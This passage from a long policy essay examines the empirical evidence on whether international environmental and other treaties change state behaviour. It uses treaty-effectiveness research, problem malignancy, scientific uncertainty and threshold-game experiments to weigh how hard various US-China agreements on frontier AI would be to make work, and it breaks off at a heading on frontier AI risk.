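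They found no significant and lasting effect in any of the 15 countries, whether they measured from 1997, when states adopted the protocol, from the year each country ratified it, or from just before it entered into force in 2005. The method did pick up a significant fall in Poland's emissions after the Soviet collapse, so it can detect a large change.

Almer and Winkler tested each country separately, which might easily miss a small effect. The acid rain protocols would have failed the same test, since none of Isaksen's national estimates was significant. In 2019 the economist Nada Maamoun used a related method to estimate the Kyoto Protocol's average effect, and concluded that it had reduced the emissions of ratifying industrialised countries by about 7 per cent. If a gap of 29 points in France's sulphur emissions can't be distinguished from chance, a 7 per cent cut in one country's carbon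 dioxide may not be either.

These results are compatible. Kyoto probably had a small average effect or none, and a large effect in any major Western country is unlikely. These figures don't measure the protocol's worldwide effect, which Almer and Winkler point out would require a twin Earth without the protocol. The figures for national emissions also don't account for production that moved abroad.

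### When nearly every important state joins

The ozone regime has the best reputation of the four, and its effect is the hardest to estimate by comparing countries. In 1997 the economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued that the early cuts in CFCs needed no treaty. Between 1986 and 1989, many countries cut emissions by more than the Montreal Protocol required, although its first limits had barely begun to apply. In their view, governments were protecting their own citizens from ultraviolet light, and the treaty formalized what they were already willing to do. Many economists thought the same about environmental agreements in general. Aakvik and Tjøtta quote a 2001 claim that such agreements "tend to codify Nash behaviour", meaning what each state would do in its own interest given what the others do.

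CFC cuts made before the Montreal Protocol's limits applied could have been a response to the expected limits. Negotiations on the limits were under way before 1987, and chemical companies could see restrictions coming. In March 1988, six months after governments signed the protocol, DuPont, the largest producer, announced that it would stop making CFCs.

Even if Murdoch and Sandler are right, their evidence ends in 1989, a year before the parties agreed to phase out CFCs completely. In 1992 the parties brought the deadline for industrialised countries forward to 1996. Developing countries, where use was still growing, accepted a deadline of 2010. It is much less likely that all these governments would have eliminated CFCs on their own, including in uses where substitutes were expensive. But this is an inference from how strict the later rules were. Almost every country that made or used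 CFCs had joined, so there were no countries left from which to build a synthetic control.

Finke analyses a compute cap that the NATO members and China would sign, and researchers would face the same difficulty with it. No weighted average of the countries left outside would resemble the United States, because none of them has a comparable AI industry. The cap would also affect those countries, either because developers moved there or because those countries could no longer rent the most capable models from abroad.

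Evidence would have to come from inside the agreement. Without a cap, one would expect training runs of many different sizes, so a cluster just below the limit would show that the cap was changing what developers did, though not by how much. Researchers would also have to decide when the agreement began. If companies scaled back their plans during negotiations, a study that started on the day the treaty took effect would treat those smaller plans as normal and underestimate the treaty's effect. The same study would overestimate the effect if companies rushed to finish large runs before the deadline.

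### What 224 studies found together

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviews the quantitative research on treaties of every kind. The team searched about 24,000 records, according to an interview with co-author Mathieu Poirier in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*. They found 224 studies, 82 of which reported their results in enough detail to pool. These covered 53 treaties in six policy fields. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports how many of the 53 had an enforcement mechanism, such as financial sanctions or expulsion.

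| Policy field | Treaties | With enforcement | Pooled result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 | Intended effect |
| Environment | 5 | 2 | No measurable effect |
| Human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security | 28 in total | 0 | No measurable effect in any of the four |

Trade and finance treaties were the only ones that consistently did what they were meant to do. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which lowered import duties, was among the most effective. Several human rights treaties were associated with worse results, most of all the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, whose members did worse on child labour and on human rights ratings. Poirier and Hoffman suggest in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences when they ignore them.

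For environmental treaties, the pooled result is weaker evidence than the article's title implies. It is based on five treaties out of hundreds. Flaws in the underlying studies also affect the result, and averaging cannot correct a bias that many of them share. Much of the early work on acid rain had the problems described above.

The common scale may also favour trade treaties. Hoffman and colleagues converted results on trade flows, emissions and torture to Z-statistics so that they could combine them. In its usual form, a Z-statistic is an estimate divided by its margin of uncertainty, so it grows with the amount of data as well as the size of the effect. Trade economists often have records for thousands of pairs of countries, while Isaksen had data on 12 members of the Helsinki Protocol. Two treaties that changed behaviour equally could therefore get quite different scores.

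Failing to detect an effect shows that a treaty had no worthwhile effect only if the confidence interval is narrow enough to rule one out. When there are few countries to study and their emissions swing with the economy, the interval can include zero even if the treaty was useful.

Hoffman and colleagues found larger effects when researchers measured them from the time states signed a treaty than from ratification or entry into force. They infer that treaties work more through negotiation, which changes what governments regard as normal, than through the later legal duty. That would explain why Isaksen's sulphur result depends on an early start. But the same pattern would appear if governments acted in anticipation of the rules, or tended to sign treaties that required what they were already doing. The measurements do not distinguish between these explanations.

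Treaties negotiated by more countries also tended to have less effect. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that consensus among many governments weakens the text. If so, an AI agreement that began with the few states able to train frontier models would avoid this problem. But small groups may instead do better because they take up easier problems or because their members already trust each other, which the United States and China do not.

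### Whether enforcement explains the successes

The finding with the most obvious lesson for AI is that only enforcement was associated with better results among the four mechanisms Hoffman and colleagues looked at in the treaties outside trade and finance. The other three were transparency (sharing information), oversight (monitoring what members do) and complaints procedures for settling grievances. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that future treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort if they lack enforcement.

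*International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, the study's research plan, was published in advance and listed enforcement among the planned comparisons, so the researchers did not find enforcement by testing one feature after another until something worked. But only two of the 33 pooled treaties outside trade and finance had enforcement, and both were environmental. Anything else those two had in common, such as a cheap substitute for the banned product or a small number of producers, would look like the effect of enforcement.

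Only trade and finance have a reasonable number of treaties both with enforcement (nine) and without it (eleven). But Poirier and Hoffman leave those treaties out when they compare the four mechanisms, so the finding comes from the part of the sample where there is least to compare.

A larger sample alone would not settle the matter, because governments do not add enforcement to treaties at random. The political scientist Ronald Mitchell, who runs the database of environmental agreements from which Isaksen took her ratification dates, has long argued that a treaty's design depends on the problem it addresses. Where states have strong reasons to cheat, those that want a treaty to work may insist on penalties. Treaties with penalties would then address the hardest problems and might perform poorly for that reason. But states may also accept penalties only when they expect to comply anyway,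 in which case enforcement would seem to work even if nobody ever used it. Comparing treaties with and without enforcement would understate the effect of enforcement in the first case and overstate it in the second.

The same reasoning applies to the mechanisms that appeared to fail. Many human rights treaties require governments to report to a committee, and some let individuals complain to one. These treaties cover how governments treat their own citizens, where violations are hard for outsiders to observe and other states have little reason to punish them. If transparency and complaints procedures are common in such treaties, they will be associated with poor results even if they help a little.

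The studies also measure different kinds of success. Researchers judge trade treaties largely by how much countries trade, which customs offices routinely record. They judge some human rights treaties by ratings based on reports of abuse, and those ratings can get worse when monitors look harder. Even within environmental research, as *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements* points out, analysts define effectiveness in different ways. Treaties can therefore appear to differ in effectiveness only because researchers measured them differently.

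The synthesis therefore gives only weak support to the claim that an AI agreement needs penalties, and hardly any if the agreement is treated as a security treaty. None of the pooled security treaties had an enforcement mechanism, so they provide no evidence of what one would have achieved. For the same reason, the finding on transparency is poor evidence that the planned incident channel between the United States and China will fail.

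Cases in which the rules changed but the problem stayed the same would provide more useful evidence. In the oil tanker regime, for example, the parties kept the limits on discharges and added a requirement for particular equipment. Comparing different treaties can also help if researchers first establish how hard each problem was to solve.

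## Problem malignancy: how far states' interests conflict

A treaty can fail because its rules are poor, or because states have strong reasons to leave restraint to others. Arild Underdal, who proposed the reference points behind the Oslo-Potsdam score, wanted to separate these explanations. He calls a problem benign if states want much the same outcome, and malign, or malignant, to the degree that their interests conflict. This distinction is central to his opening chapter in Miles's *Environmental regime effectiveness* (2002), the main book from a joint project of researchers in Oslo and Seattle.

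### What makes a problem malign

Underdal's measure of malignancy has three components. The most important is incongruity, a mismatch between the costs and benefits that one government considers and those that fall on all states together. This mismatch creates the gap between what governments do alone and the collective optimum. Suppose a filter on a power station costs 10 and prevents damage worth 30, only 6 of it at home. The government compares 10 with 6 and does not install the filter, although the countries together would gain 20 from it.

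Asymmetry means that states are in different positions, so they want different things. A country upstream can dump waste in a river while the country downstream suffers all the damage. Mitchell, Underdal and colleagues report in *Intergovernmental Institutions* that states negotiate more easily over a shared resource that they all use and damage.

Cumulative cleavages exist when the same states are on the same side in every dispute. If a country would lose from emission cuts but gain from a technology fund, negotiators can offer it the fund in exchange for accepting the cuts, but they have nothing to offer a country that would lose from both.

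Climate change is malign in more than one way. Skodvin's *The challenges of effective international climate cooperation in an unequal world* describes a "malignant incentive structure" that encourages states to free-ride, benefiting from other countries' cuts without making their own. *Climate Change and International Relations (After Kyoto)* (2017) adds that the states most responsible for the problem are often not the most vulnerable to it.

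A problem is malign to the extent that states' interests conflict, however hard or easy it is to understand. *Explaining Regime Effectiveness*, the plan for a group that Underdal led at the Centre for Advanced Study (CAS) in Oslo, treats intellectual complexity and political benignity as separate influences on how easily a problem can be solved. A crop disease might baffle scientists even though every government wants to get rid of it. The remedy for overhunting is simply to kill fewer animals, but each hunter would rather the others did so.

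The distinction also guards against circular reasoning. If researchers call a problem malign because states failed to solve it, they cannot then use malignancy to explain the failure. They have to judge malignancy from what each state stood to gain or lose.

### The ozone layer and the whales

Perfectly benign problems seldom need a treaty, so environmental examples are only relatively benign. The ozone layer was one of the more benign cases for rich countries. Murdoch and Sandler argued that a government that cut CFCs protected its own citizens. Developing countries, whose CFC use was still growing, had more to lose from a ban, so the problem was more malign for them.

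Whaling was much more malign. In the 1930s, Norway and Britain took over 95 per cent of the high-seas catch, and whale oil was a significant industry for both. *The Effectiveness of the International Whaling Commission* (Andresen 1993) describes how the commission, set up under a 1946 convention, tried to manage the hunt. Its annual quota for the Antarctic was 16,000 "blue whale units", with one blue whale equal to two fin whales or six sei whales. Three scientists had more or less guessed the figure, and one recalled that the others liked 16,000 because it looked more reliable than 15,000 or 20,000.

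The commission did not divide the quota between countries or limit the number of factory ships, so any whale that one fleet spared was available to another. The result was a race known as the "whaling Olympics". During the 1950s, most of the commission's scientists came to think that the quota was too high, but the members did not lower it. By 1965 the catch had fallen to 4,500 units, and the whalers could no longer find enough whales to fill even their reduced quotas.

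The commission became more effective from the mid-1960s. In 1967, for the first time, it set a quota below the scientists' estimate of what the stock could sustain. By the end of the decade, only Japan and the Soviet Union were still whaling in the Antarctic, and national quotas had reduced the competition between fleets. Andresen thinks the whaling nations could hardly have achieved as much without the commission.

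This comparison is useful because the convention stayed the same while the competition weakened. But the science had also improved, and members had less to compete for once the most valuable stocks had collapsed. National quotas also complicate the comparison because they changed the regime's own rules. By dividing the catch, the members removed part of the incentive to race.

### How two research teams measured malignancy

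*The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (Breitmeier, Underdal and Young, 2011) compared two databases that let researchers check whether malign problems generally lead to less effective regimes.

The Oslo-Seattle database covers 14 regimes, including those for ozone, acid rain, oil pollution from ships and whaling. Two of the 14, on satellite communications and nuclear non-proliferation, are not environmental. Fourteen cases are too few for statistics, so the team divided regimes into components, and into periods before and after major changes. That produced 44 cases, of which 37 were usable. Team members wrote case studies and then turned them into scores. They judged malignancy by how the parties themselves saw the problem, on a scale from 1 (predominantly benign) to 4 (strongly malign). In the 2011 comparison, problems that scored 3 or 4 received further points for asymmetry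 and cumulative cleavages.

The International Regimes Database covers 23 regimes, which its creators divided into 92 elements in much the same way. Outside experts coded the elements by answering a questionnaire with more than 200 variables. Two experts, usually a political scientist and a lawyer, independently coded each of 80 elements, and one expert coded each of the other 12, for a total of 172 codings. Breitmeier and colleagues measured malignancy by adding the experts' ratings of how strongly states were tempted to disobey the rules and how incompatible their interests were.

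These two ratings measure slightly different things. When Breitmeier and colleagues used only the temptation to disobey, one of their findings about powerful states reversed.

The databases also define success differently. In the Oslo-Seattle project, coders estimated how far behaviour had changed compared with what would have happened without the regime, and how close the result came to the collective optimum. In the International Regimes Database, experts rated how well states had complied and how much of that compliance the regime had caused, and Breitmeier and colleagues multiplied the two ratings. They scored changes in the problem itself the same way.

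### What the databases show

Breitmeier and colleagues first calculated partial correlations between how malign a problem was and how much regimes achieved. They controlled for one other factor at a time, such as how well states understood the problem, and averaged the results. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and a negative one here means that regimes achieved less when the problem was more malign.

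| Database | Measure of success | Average partial correlation with malignancy | Cases or codings used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo-Seattle | Behaviour change | −0.11 | 29 to 35 |
| Oslo-Seattle | Closeness to the optimum | −0.12 | 29 to 35 |
| International Regimes Database | Compliance | −0.27 | 75 to 129 |
| International Regimes Database | Change in the problem | −0.31 | 75 to 129 |

All four averages have the sign that Underdal's theory predicts, but none is large. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that is associated with variation in the other. For compliance that share is about 7 per cent, and for behaviour change in the Oslo-Seattle cases it is about 1 per cent.

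The researchers then classed every result as "high" or "low" and used logistic regression, which can allow for several factors at once, to estimate how each factor changes the odds of a high result. Across the two databases, they report nine coefficients for malignancy on its own. Eight are negative, but none of the nine is statistically significant, even at the lenient 10 per cent level. The eight negative coefficients are also not independent of one another, because the models reuse the same cases.

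One of these coefficients, for behaviour change in the Oslo-Seattle cases, is −0.277 with a standard error of 0.508. Taken at face value, each step up a short malignancy scale multiplies the odds of substantial behaviour change by 0.76. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.28 to 2.05, so the estimate is consistent with anything from a cut of nearly three quarters in the odds to a doubling.

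With so few cases, the study could easily have missed a real effect. If the true correlation were −0.27, a sample of 32 independent cases would give a significant result only about three times in ten. Most of the Oslo-Seattle cases were also malign. In one part of the analysis, only 12 counted as non-malignant, leaving few for comparison.

The International Regimes Database is larger, and its partial correlations are statistically significant. But two experts' opinions of the same element are not independent observations. With 100 independent codings, the 95 per cent interval around −0.27 would run from about −0.44 to −0.08. With about 50, it would just reach zero. Many elements also belong to the same regime, so the database's codings may carry less information than even 50 independent ones.

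The correlations may also be too high or too low for other reasons. An expert who knew that a regime had failed may have remembered its problem as more malign than it looked at the time, which would exaggerate the link. Selection probably has the opposite effect, because neither database includes problems so malign that states never created a regime. Mitchell and colleagues expect stronger monitoring and enforcement provisions where members are tempted to cheat, and these may also hide some of the harm that malignancy does.

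Malignancy may also affect compliance and effectiveness differently. States comply readily when a problem is benign, but many would have done the same without a treaty, so the regime changes little. Malign problems make compliance harder to get but leave more behaviour for a regime to change. Because the databases measure only the regime's contribution, these two tendencies may partly cancel out.

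The evidence shows that malignancy alone does not determine whether a treaty succeeds. Breitmeier and colleagues also looked for combinations of conditions that went with particular results. In the Oslo-Seattle cases, some regimes changed behaviour despite a malign problem when states understood the problem well and the regime had other advantages. In the International Regimes Database, some combinations that went with little improvement involved problems that were well understood and not malign. The Oslo-Seattle team had already concluded that malignancy was not critical by itself and did most damage when states also understood the problem poorly.

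Malignancy is therefore a reasonable way to judge which agreements will be harder to make work, but a poor way to predict how much harder they will be.

### Why AI may be more malign than pollution

Governments that limit frontier AI may give an economic and military advantage to a rival that does not. Environmental treaties also raise economic concerns, since a steel company that pays for filters may lose customers to one that does not. But cutting sulphur emissions faster than a neighbour does not weaken a country militarily.

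A simple game shows how much difference the rivalry makes. Suppose a state gains 6 from unrestricted AI development but creates a risk with an expected loss of 8 for each of the two states. Without rivalry, each state would hold back for its own sake, because it would gain 6 and lose 8 by developing AI. Now suppose a state that develops AI while its rival holds back gains another 5, and the rival loses 5. The table shows one state's payoff from each combination of choices.

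| | Rival holds back | Rival develops |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 0 | −13 |
| **Develop** | 3 | −10 |

The state is better off developing whatever the rival does. The same is true of the rival, so both develop and end up with −10, when they would have had 0 if neither had developed. This happens whenever the risk from each developer lowers each state's payoff by between 3 and 11. Without the rivalry, the range would be only 3 to 6.

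Official conduct in 2026 suggests that the rivalry matters a great deal, at least to the US government. It kept chip export controls out of its incident proposal and tightened them just before the Shenzhen summit. Bessent's warning about Chinese models is also an argument for staying ahead, and it would apply even if the government took AI risks very seriously.

Xi may have called for coordination on safety because Beijing sees a more benign problem, or because China is behind and would benefit from a limit that stopped the leader while others caught up. China also risks little by calling for coordination while Washington refuses binding rules. Statements like his are therefore weak evidence of what either government would accept. The export controls are better evidence because they cost American companies sales.

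An equal cap on the size of models that both countries may train would remove some of the fear of falling behind, since neither would have to hold back alone. But it would not preserve the American lead. China could catch up by reaching the limit, while the United States could advance only through better algorithms and other improvements that the cap does not cover. Finke's estimate of a seven-month lead implies that China could catch up fairly soon.

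### Why AI may be less malign than pollution

Sulphur from British power stations damaged lakes in Scandinavia, so Britain could save money by not cutting its emissions while other countries bore the damage. If a company lost control of a powerful AI system, its own country would probably suffer too, and perhaps first. This gives every developer's government a selfish reason for caution, much as rich countries had one to protect the ozone layer. In the game above, each state would hold back unilaterally if it thought its own development created an expected loss to itself of more than 11.

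The incident channel and the reported understanding on military AI suggest that the United States and China act on interests of this kind to some extent. Neither government benefits if software starts a war without its approval, and their negotiators reportedly still had to define a serious loss of control, among other terms.

But shared harm does not guarantee restraint. The whaling nations destroyed the stocks their own industry depended on, because each bore only part of the loss from the whales it killed and would have lost the catch to others by waiting. The argument also depends on what governments believe. If they think catastrophe is very unlikely, they have almost no selfish reason for caution. If each trusts its own developers and distrusts the rival's, fear of an accident can become a reason to develop the technology before the rival does.

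How the risk grows with the number of developers also matters. The game assumed that a second developer doubles it. Suppose instead that one dangerous system is enough to cause the catastrophe, and that the risk lowers each state's payoff by 12 as soon as anyone develops AI without restraint. A state that went ahead alone would get 6 + 5 − 12 = −1, so it would do better to hold back as long as its rival did. But if its rival went ahead, the state would get −17 by holding back and −6 by going ahead, so it would go ahead too.

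Game theorists call this an assurance problem. It is less malign than the trap described earlier, because each state would willingly keep to an agreement if it were confident that the other was doing so. Reliable verification might then be enough to sustain an agreement without heavy penalties. Which game describes frontier AI depends on how large governments think the risk is compared with the advantage of being ahead, and their public statements do not make this clear.

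### Rating AI on the three components

Incongruity is high for AI as a whole because a company and its government keep most of the profit and military advantage from a more capable model, while people everywhere share the risk of a catastrophe.

States' interests in AI safety are partly asymmetric. The United States and China both develop frontier AI and would both suffer from an accident, so their positions are more alike than those of an upstream and a downstream country on a river. But one is ahead, so their interests differ on where to set a limit. Most other countries would bear the risk without having a leading developer of their own.

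Cleavages between the United States and China are largely cumulative. They compete over models, chips, trade and military power, and a concession on one can weaken a government's position on the others. But both governments may want to keep the most dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and smaller states, which could put them on the same side against countries that want wider access.

The small number of leading developers also helps. Mitchell and colleagues note that problems involving few states are easier to resolve than global ones. That advantage would shrink if better algorithms or cheaper chips allowed many more countries to train dangerous systems.

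### How the rating changes with the agreement

The table rates each proposed agreement separately on the Oslo-Seattle scale from 1 to 4. A single score for "AI" would be misleading, because each agreement would require states to give up something different. The ratings are judgements based on the incentives described above, and another coder could reasonably change most of them by a point.

| Agreement | Main conflict of interests | Likely rating |
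|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | Each state wants warnings but may hide its own failures | 2 |
| Safeguards against misuse | Companies with weaker safeguards may win customers | 2 to 3 |
| Shared safety standards with inspection | Inspectors may learn commercial and military secrets | 3 |
| International chip controls | The leading chip supplier must help a rival that accepts inspection | 4 |
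| Cap on training compute | The leader gives up part of its advantage, and each state gains by cheating | 4 |

Incident notification is the most benign of these agreements, since a warning that an AI system has escaped control may help both countries contain it. Some conflict remains because each government would like to receive every warning without sharing all of its own, especially those about military systems.

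Safeguards against misuse would require developers to stop their models from helping people with acts such as making biological weapons or attacking power grids. Neither the United States nor China benefits if terrorists can do these things. The malignancy rating depends on the kind of misuse the agreement covers. Governments are likely to agree more readily on biological weapons than on hacking, because their own intelligence services hack each other's countries. Safeguards are also a bigger sacrifice for a country whose companies let anyone download their models, since users can then try to remove the protections.

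A compute cap combines the worst features, because states would forgo gains they value highly, a violator could gain a military advantage, and the two most important parties would disagree about where to set the limit. The rating might fall to 3 if both governments came to believe that models above the cap were as likely to escape their developers' control as to serve them. A serious accident might persuade them, though each might also blame it on the other's carelessness.

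The environmental record gives some support to this order, mainly through the incentives involved and the contrast between the two periods of whaling. The regression coefficients cannot support a statement such as "a cap is half as likely to succeed as a notification duty". An agreement with a low malignancy rating may still achieve little, since the United States and China might have reported most incidents to each other without a notification duty.

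## Scientific knowledge of the problem

States' understanding of a problem predicted the success of environmental regimes more consistently than the degree of conflict between their interests did. Researchers in this field call a poorly understood problem "uncertain", meaning that experts know little about its causes, its size or how to remedy it.

### Uncertainty in the two databases

Breitmeier and colleagues ran the same tests for uncertainty as for malignancy. In the Oslo-Seattle cases, uncertainty had an average partial correlation of −0.36 with behaviour change and −0.31 with closeness to the optimum. In the International Regimes Database, the average was −0.30 with compliance and −0.20 with change in the problem. Of these four outcomes, only change in the problem was more strongly correlated with malignancy than with uncertainty.

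The regressions show a large negative effect of uncertainty on compliance. After controlling for malignancy, voting rules and the distribution of power, Breitmeier and colleagues estimated a coefficient of −1.98 for uncertainty (standard error 0.65). Each one-step increase in uncertainty, on a scale of at most three values, therefore multiplied the odds of high compliance by 0.14. A regime with an even chance of high compliance would have only a 12 per cent chance after one step (95 per cent confidence interval 4 to 33 per cent). The true interval is probably wider, because the 69 codings behind this estimate are not independent. In three other models, the coefficient was between −2.2 and −3.5.

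The other regression results are weaker. For behaviour change in the Oslo-Seattle cases, the coefficients were −1.64 and −1.34, and only the first was significant even at the 10 per cent level. For change in the problem, the coefficients from the International Regimes Database were −0.40 and −0.06, which could easily be due to chance.

Uncertainty seems to do most harm when the problem is also malign. In the Oslo-Seattle cases, a regime with high capacity had a 95 per cent chance of substantially changing behaviour if the problem was well understood and not malign, compared with 11 per cent for a regime with low capacity facing a malign and poorly understood problem. Because the regimes' capacity also differs, the gap does not measure the effect of knowledge alone.

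In the regressions on the International Regimes Database, neither uncertainty nor malignancy was significantly related to change in the problem when each had its own coefficient. When Breitmeier and colleagues added the two scores together, the coefficient on the sum was between −0.87 and −1.51 and was significant in all four models. A sum of two harmful conditions can predict failure better than either alone even if they don't interact, so this result does not prove an interaction. In separate checks, each condition did more damage when the other was present, clearly in the Oslo-Seattle cases and more weakly in the larger database. The checks showed no such pattern for compliance.

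### Combinations of conditions

Regression estimates the average effect of each condition. Qualitative comparative analysis, which the sociologist Charles Ragin introduced in the 1980s, is used to find combinations of conditions that occur with success or failure. The researcher records each condition as present or absent and groups the regimes that have the same combination. If nearly all the regimes in a group succeeded, that combination counts as a pathway to success.

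The researcher then simplifies the pathways by removing conditions that made no difference. If regimes with good knowledge and majority voting succeeded whether or not the most powerful states wanted strong rules, the researcher removes power from the pathway. Knowledge remains in the pathway if regimes with majority voting but poor knowledge failed.

Good scientific knowledge of the problem was part of all but one of the pathways to high effectiveness in the Oslo-Seattle cases. A typical pathway combined it with majority voting and a balance of power in favour of "pushers", the states that press for stronger rules. In the exception, powerful pushers and strong institutions changed behaviour without good knowledge. In the International Regimes Database, every pathway to success included good knowledge. Poor knowledge was part of only six of the nine Oslo-Seattle pathways to low effectiveness,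 so a regime can fail even when the problem is well understood.

These results depend on where the researchers set the cutoff between "high" and "low", and some pathways rest on only two or three observations. A condition can also stay in a pathway only because the sample included no regime that lacked it in otherwise similar circumstances. Hindsight may have biased the coders' ratings here too. Still, the partial correlations and the pathways support the same conclusion in both databases, unlike those for malignancy.

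### How acid rain research changed what governments believed

Regimes can also produce knowledge themselves, which Young thinks people often overlook. They appear better at this than at solving problems. On a scale from 0 to 1, the Oslo-Seattle regimes averaged 0.82 for improving knowledge and 0.46 for solving the problem.

The acid rain regime began with research. In October 1967, the Swedish scientist Svante Odén argued in a newspaper that sulphur emissions across Europe were making rain and lakes more acid. *Acid rain and air pollution* (Grennfelt, Engleryd and colleagues, 2019) describes how most delegates at the OECD, the organisation of industrialised countries, were sceptical and thought that sulphur was a local problem that taller chimneys would solve. They changed their minds after the Swedish delegate pointed out that fallout from Chinese nuclear tests had travelled between continents.

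Eleven countries then worked together to trace the sulphur. They compiled emissions inventories, sampled air and rain, and used atmospheric models to calculate how much of each country's sulphur came down in each of the others. The resulting tables became known as "blame matrices". In 1977, the project concluded that emissions from other countries measurably affected the air in every European country.

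A permanent programme called EMEP took over the work that year and brought in Eastern Europe. The 1979 convention made EMEP part of the regime, and a 1984 protocol secured its funding. By the mid-1990s, according to *Acid Lessons?* (Wettestad 1996), it had about 100 measuring stations in 33 countries, with two coordinating centres in Oslo and one in Moscow. Its 1995 budget was about 1.9 million dollars. Both blocs ran part of the programme, so neither had to take the other's science on trust.

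The matrices also showed each government how much of its pollution fell on its own territory, according to UNECE (2019), the UN commission that hosts the convention. This kind of knowledge can make a problem less malign. In the earlier example, a government refused to install a filter that cost 10 because it would prevent damage worth only 6 at home. If research shows that the filter would actually prevent damage worth 12 at home, the government will install it in its own interest.

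West Germany changed its policy for roughly this reason. Sprinz and Wahl's *Reversing Course* describes it as one of the most forceful opponents of sulphur cuts until 1982, because it assumed its own ecosystems suffered little damage. Scandinavian warnings had no effect. Then German soil scientists linked sulphur to dying forests, and by June 1983 West Germany was supporting the Nordic proposal for a 30 per cent cut. National surveys classed 10 per cent of the forest area as moderately to seriously ill in 1983 and 17 per cent in 1984.

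Most of the evidence that persuaded the Germans came from their own research, not from EMEP, and it was partly wrong. Researchers later concluded that many factors, not just air pollution, had damaged the forests, and Grennfelt and colleagues say the alarm was often exaggerated. Politics also mattered, because the Green Party was winning votes on the issue. The German case shows that a government may reverse its position once it believes it is harming its own country, even if the science is unsettled.

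Britain had less reason to change. The wind carried much of its sulphur abroad, while other countries caused only about 10 per cent of the acidity in British rain. *Transboundary Air Pollution in Europe*, written at the time, reports that British officials did not consider acidification a serious problem at home. But many rural areas had no monitoring stations until the late 1980s, including Wales, which turned out to be among the worst affected.

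The state-owned electricity company, which would have had to pay for the filters, funded almost half of British acid rain research in the early 1980s. In 1984, the environment ministry wanted to join the countries promising a 30 per cent cut, but the company argued successfully that the science was too uncertain. Wettestad cites the view that uncertainty served as a "fig leaf" for economic and political interests. That would help to explain why uncertainty does more harm when interests conflict, because a reluctant government can use every gap in the evidence as a reason to wait.

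The same company later paid for a joint study with Scandinavian scientists on how acid rain affected lakes and fish in Norway and Sweden. In 1986, after its chairman had visited Scandinavia and the first results had come in, the company announced it would fit sulphur filters to three power stations. Wettestad reports that the study influenced this decision, but the company was also under pressure from Scandinavia and the European Community. Work on the filters began only in the early 1990s.

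Shared research probably did more to shape what governments were willing to negotiate than to reduce their emissions in the 1980s. Wettestad attributes most of the sulphur cuts in Britain, the Netherlands and Norway to recession, changes in fuel and other causes outside environmental policy. In 1988, the parties decided to base new negotiations on critical loads, and each country began mapping its own. A research institute in Austria built a model that calculated the cheapest way to protect the ecosystems on those maps, and governments used it to negotiate the national ceilings in the 1994 protocol. Governments could recheck the model's data, which made them more willing to accept its results.

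### Experiments with a dangerous threshold

Historical cases seldom show what would have happened if states had known more, but economists can vary how much participants know in a laboratory. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested whether groups would cooperate to avoid a catastrophe when they did not know the exact threshold that would trigger it.

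Four hundred students at the University of Magdeburg played a game in 40 groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each, and up to ten more costing €1 each, to a common pool. Each player received €0.05 for every chip in the pool, but lost €15 if the pool fell short of a threshold. The players first proposed a group target and pledged a personal contribution, neither of which was binding. They then chose in private how much to contribute.

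In half of the groups, the players knew that the threshold was 150 chips. An equal share was 15 chips, which cost €6. If everyone else contributed 15, a player who held back would save at most €6 and lose €15, so contributing left the player better off. Of these 20 groups, 18 avoided the loss. Knowing that the loss would be exactly €15, rather than only that it would be between €10 and €20, made no significant difference.

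The other 20 groups knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely. Above 100, each extra chip lowered the chance of the loss by one percentage point. That reduction was worth €0.15 to the buyer, or €0.20 including the ordinary payment, but an expensive chip cost €1. The same chip was worth €2 to the group as a whole. All 20 groups ended in catastrophe, and 16 of them had contributed too little to have any chance of avoiding it.

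Players who faced an uncertain threshold promised more and contributed less than players who knew the threshold. On average, their groups proposed targets of about 167 chips and contributed about 79. When the threshold was known, 98 per cent of players contributed at least what they had pledged, but when it was uncertain, about four in five contributed less than they had pledged.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then tested how much uncertainty a group could tolerate by comparing five ranges around 150, with ten groups for each. The middle column of the table, calculated from the rules of the game, shows how much one more chip was worth to its buyer once the pool had reached the bottom of the range.

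| Threshold | Value of one more chip to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 for the chip that reaches 150 | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 |

Cooperation collapsed where an expensive chip was no longer worth its price of €1. In the 145 to 155 condition, the six groups that were not certain to avoid the loss had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding it. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 did not save any group, but narrowing it from 20 to 10 helped all of them. The first and last rows match the results of the 2012 experiment, so the two studies may share data.

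Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* gives the theory behind these results. If everyone knows where the catastrophe begins and it is bad enough, the threat of it enforces the agreement. This is the assurance problem described earlier, in which each state will hold back if it trusts the others to do so. If the threshold is uncertain, each state again has an incentive not to hold back, even though all would be better off if they did, because one state's restraint reduces the risk only slightly.

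Students playing once for a few euros represent governments poorly. The players had equal resources and no voters or companies to answer to. They could not punish broken pledges or renegotiate after seeing what others did. None of them gained from another player's loss, so the experiments left out the rivalry that makes AI a more malign problem. However, the collapse follows from simple arithmetic that should hold for any party that compares its own costs with its own benefits.

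Real uncertainty is also worse than uncertainty in the laboratory. *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) points out that the earlier experiments gave players the exact probabilities. When players did not know the probabilities either, groups found it especially hard to cooperate, though early signs that others would contribute helped. Even when the size of the loss was uncertain, it was never below €10, which was more than an equal share cost. The finding that uncertainty about the damage does not reduce cooperation may therefore not apply to a danger that some governments think does not exist.

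### What is known about frontier AI risk

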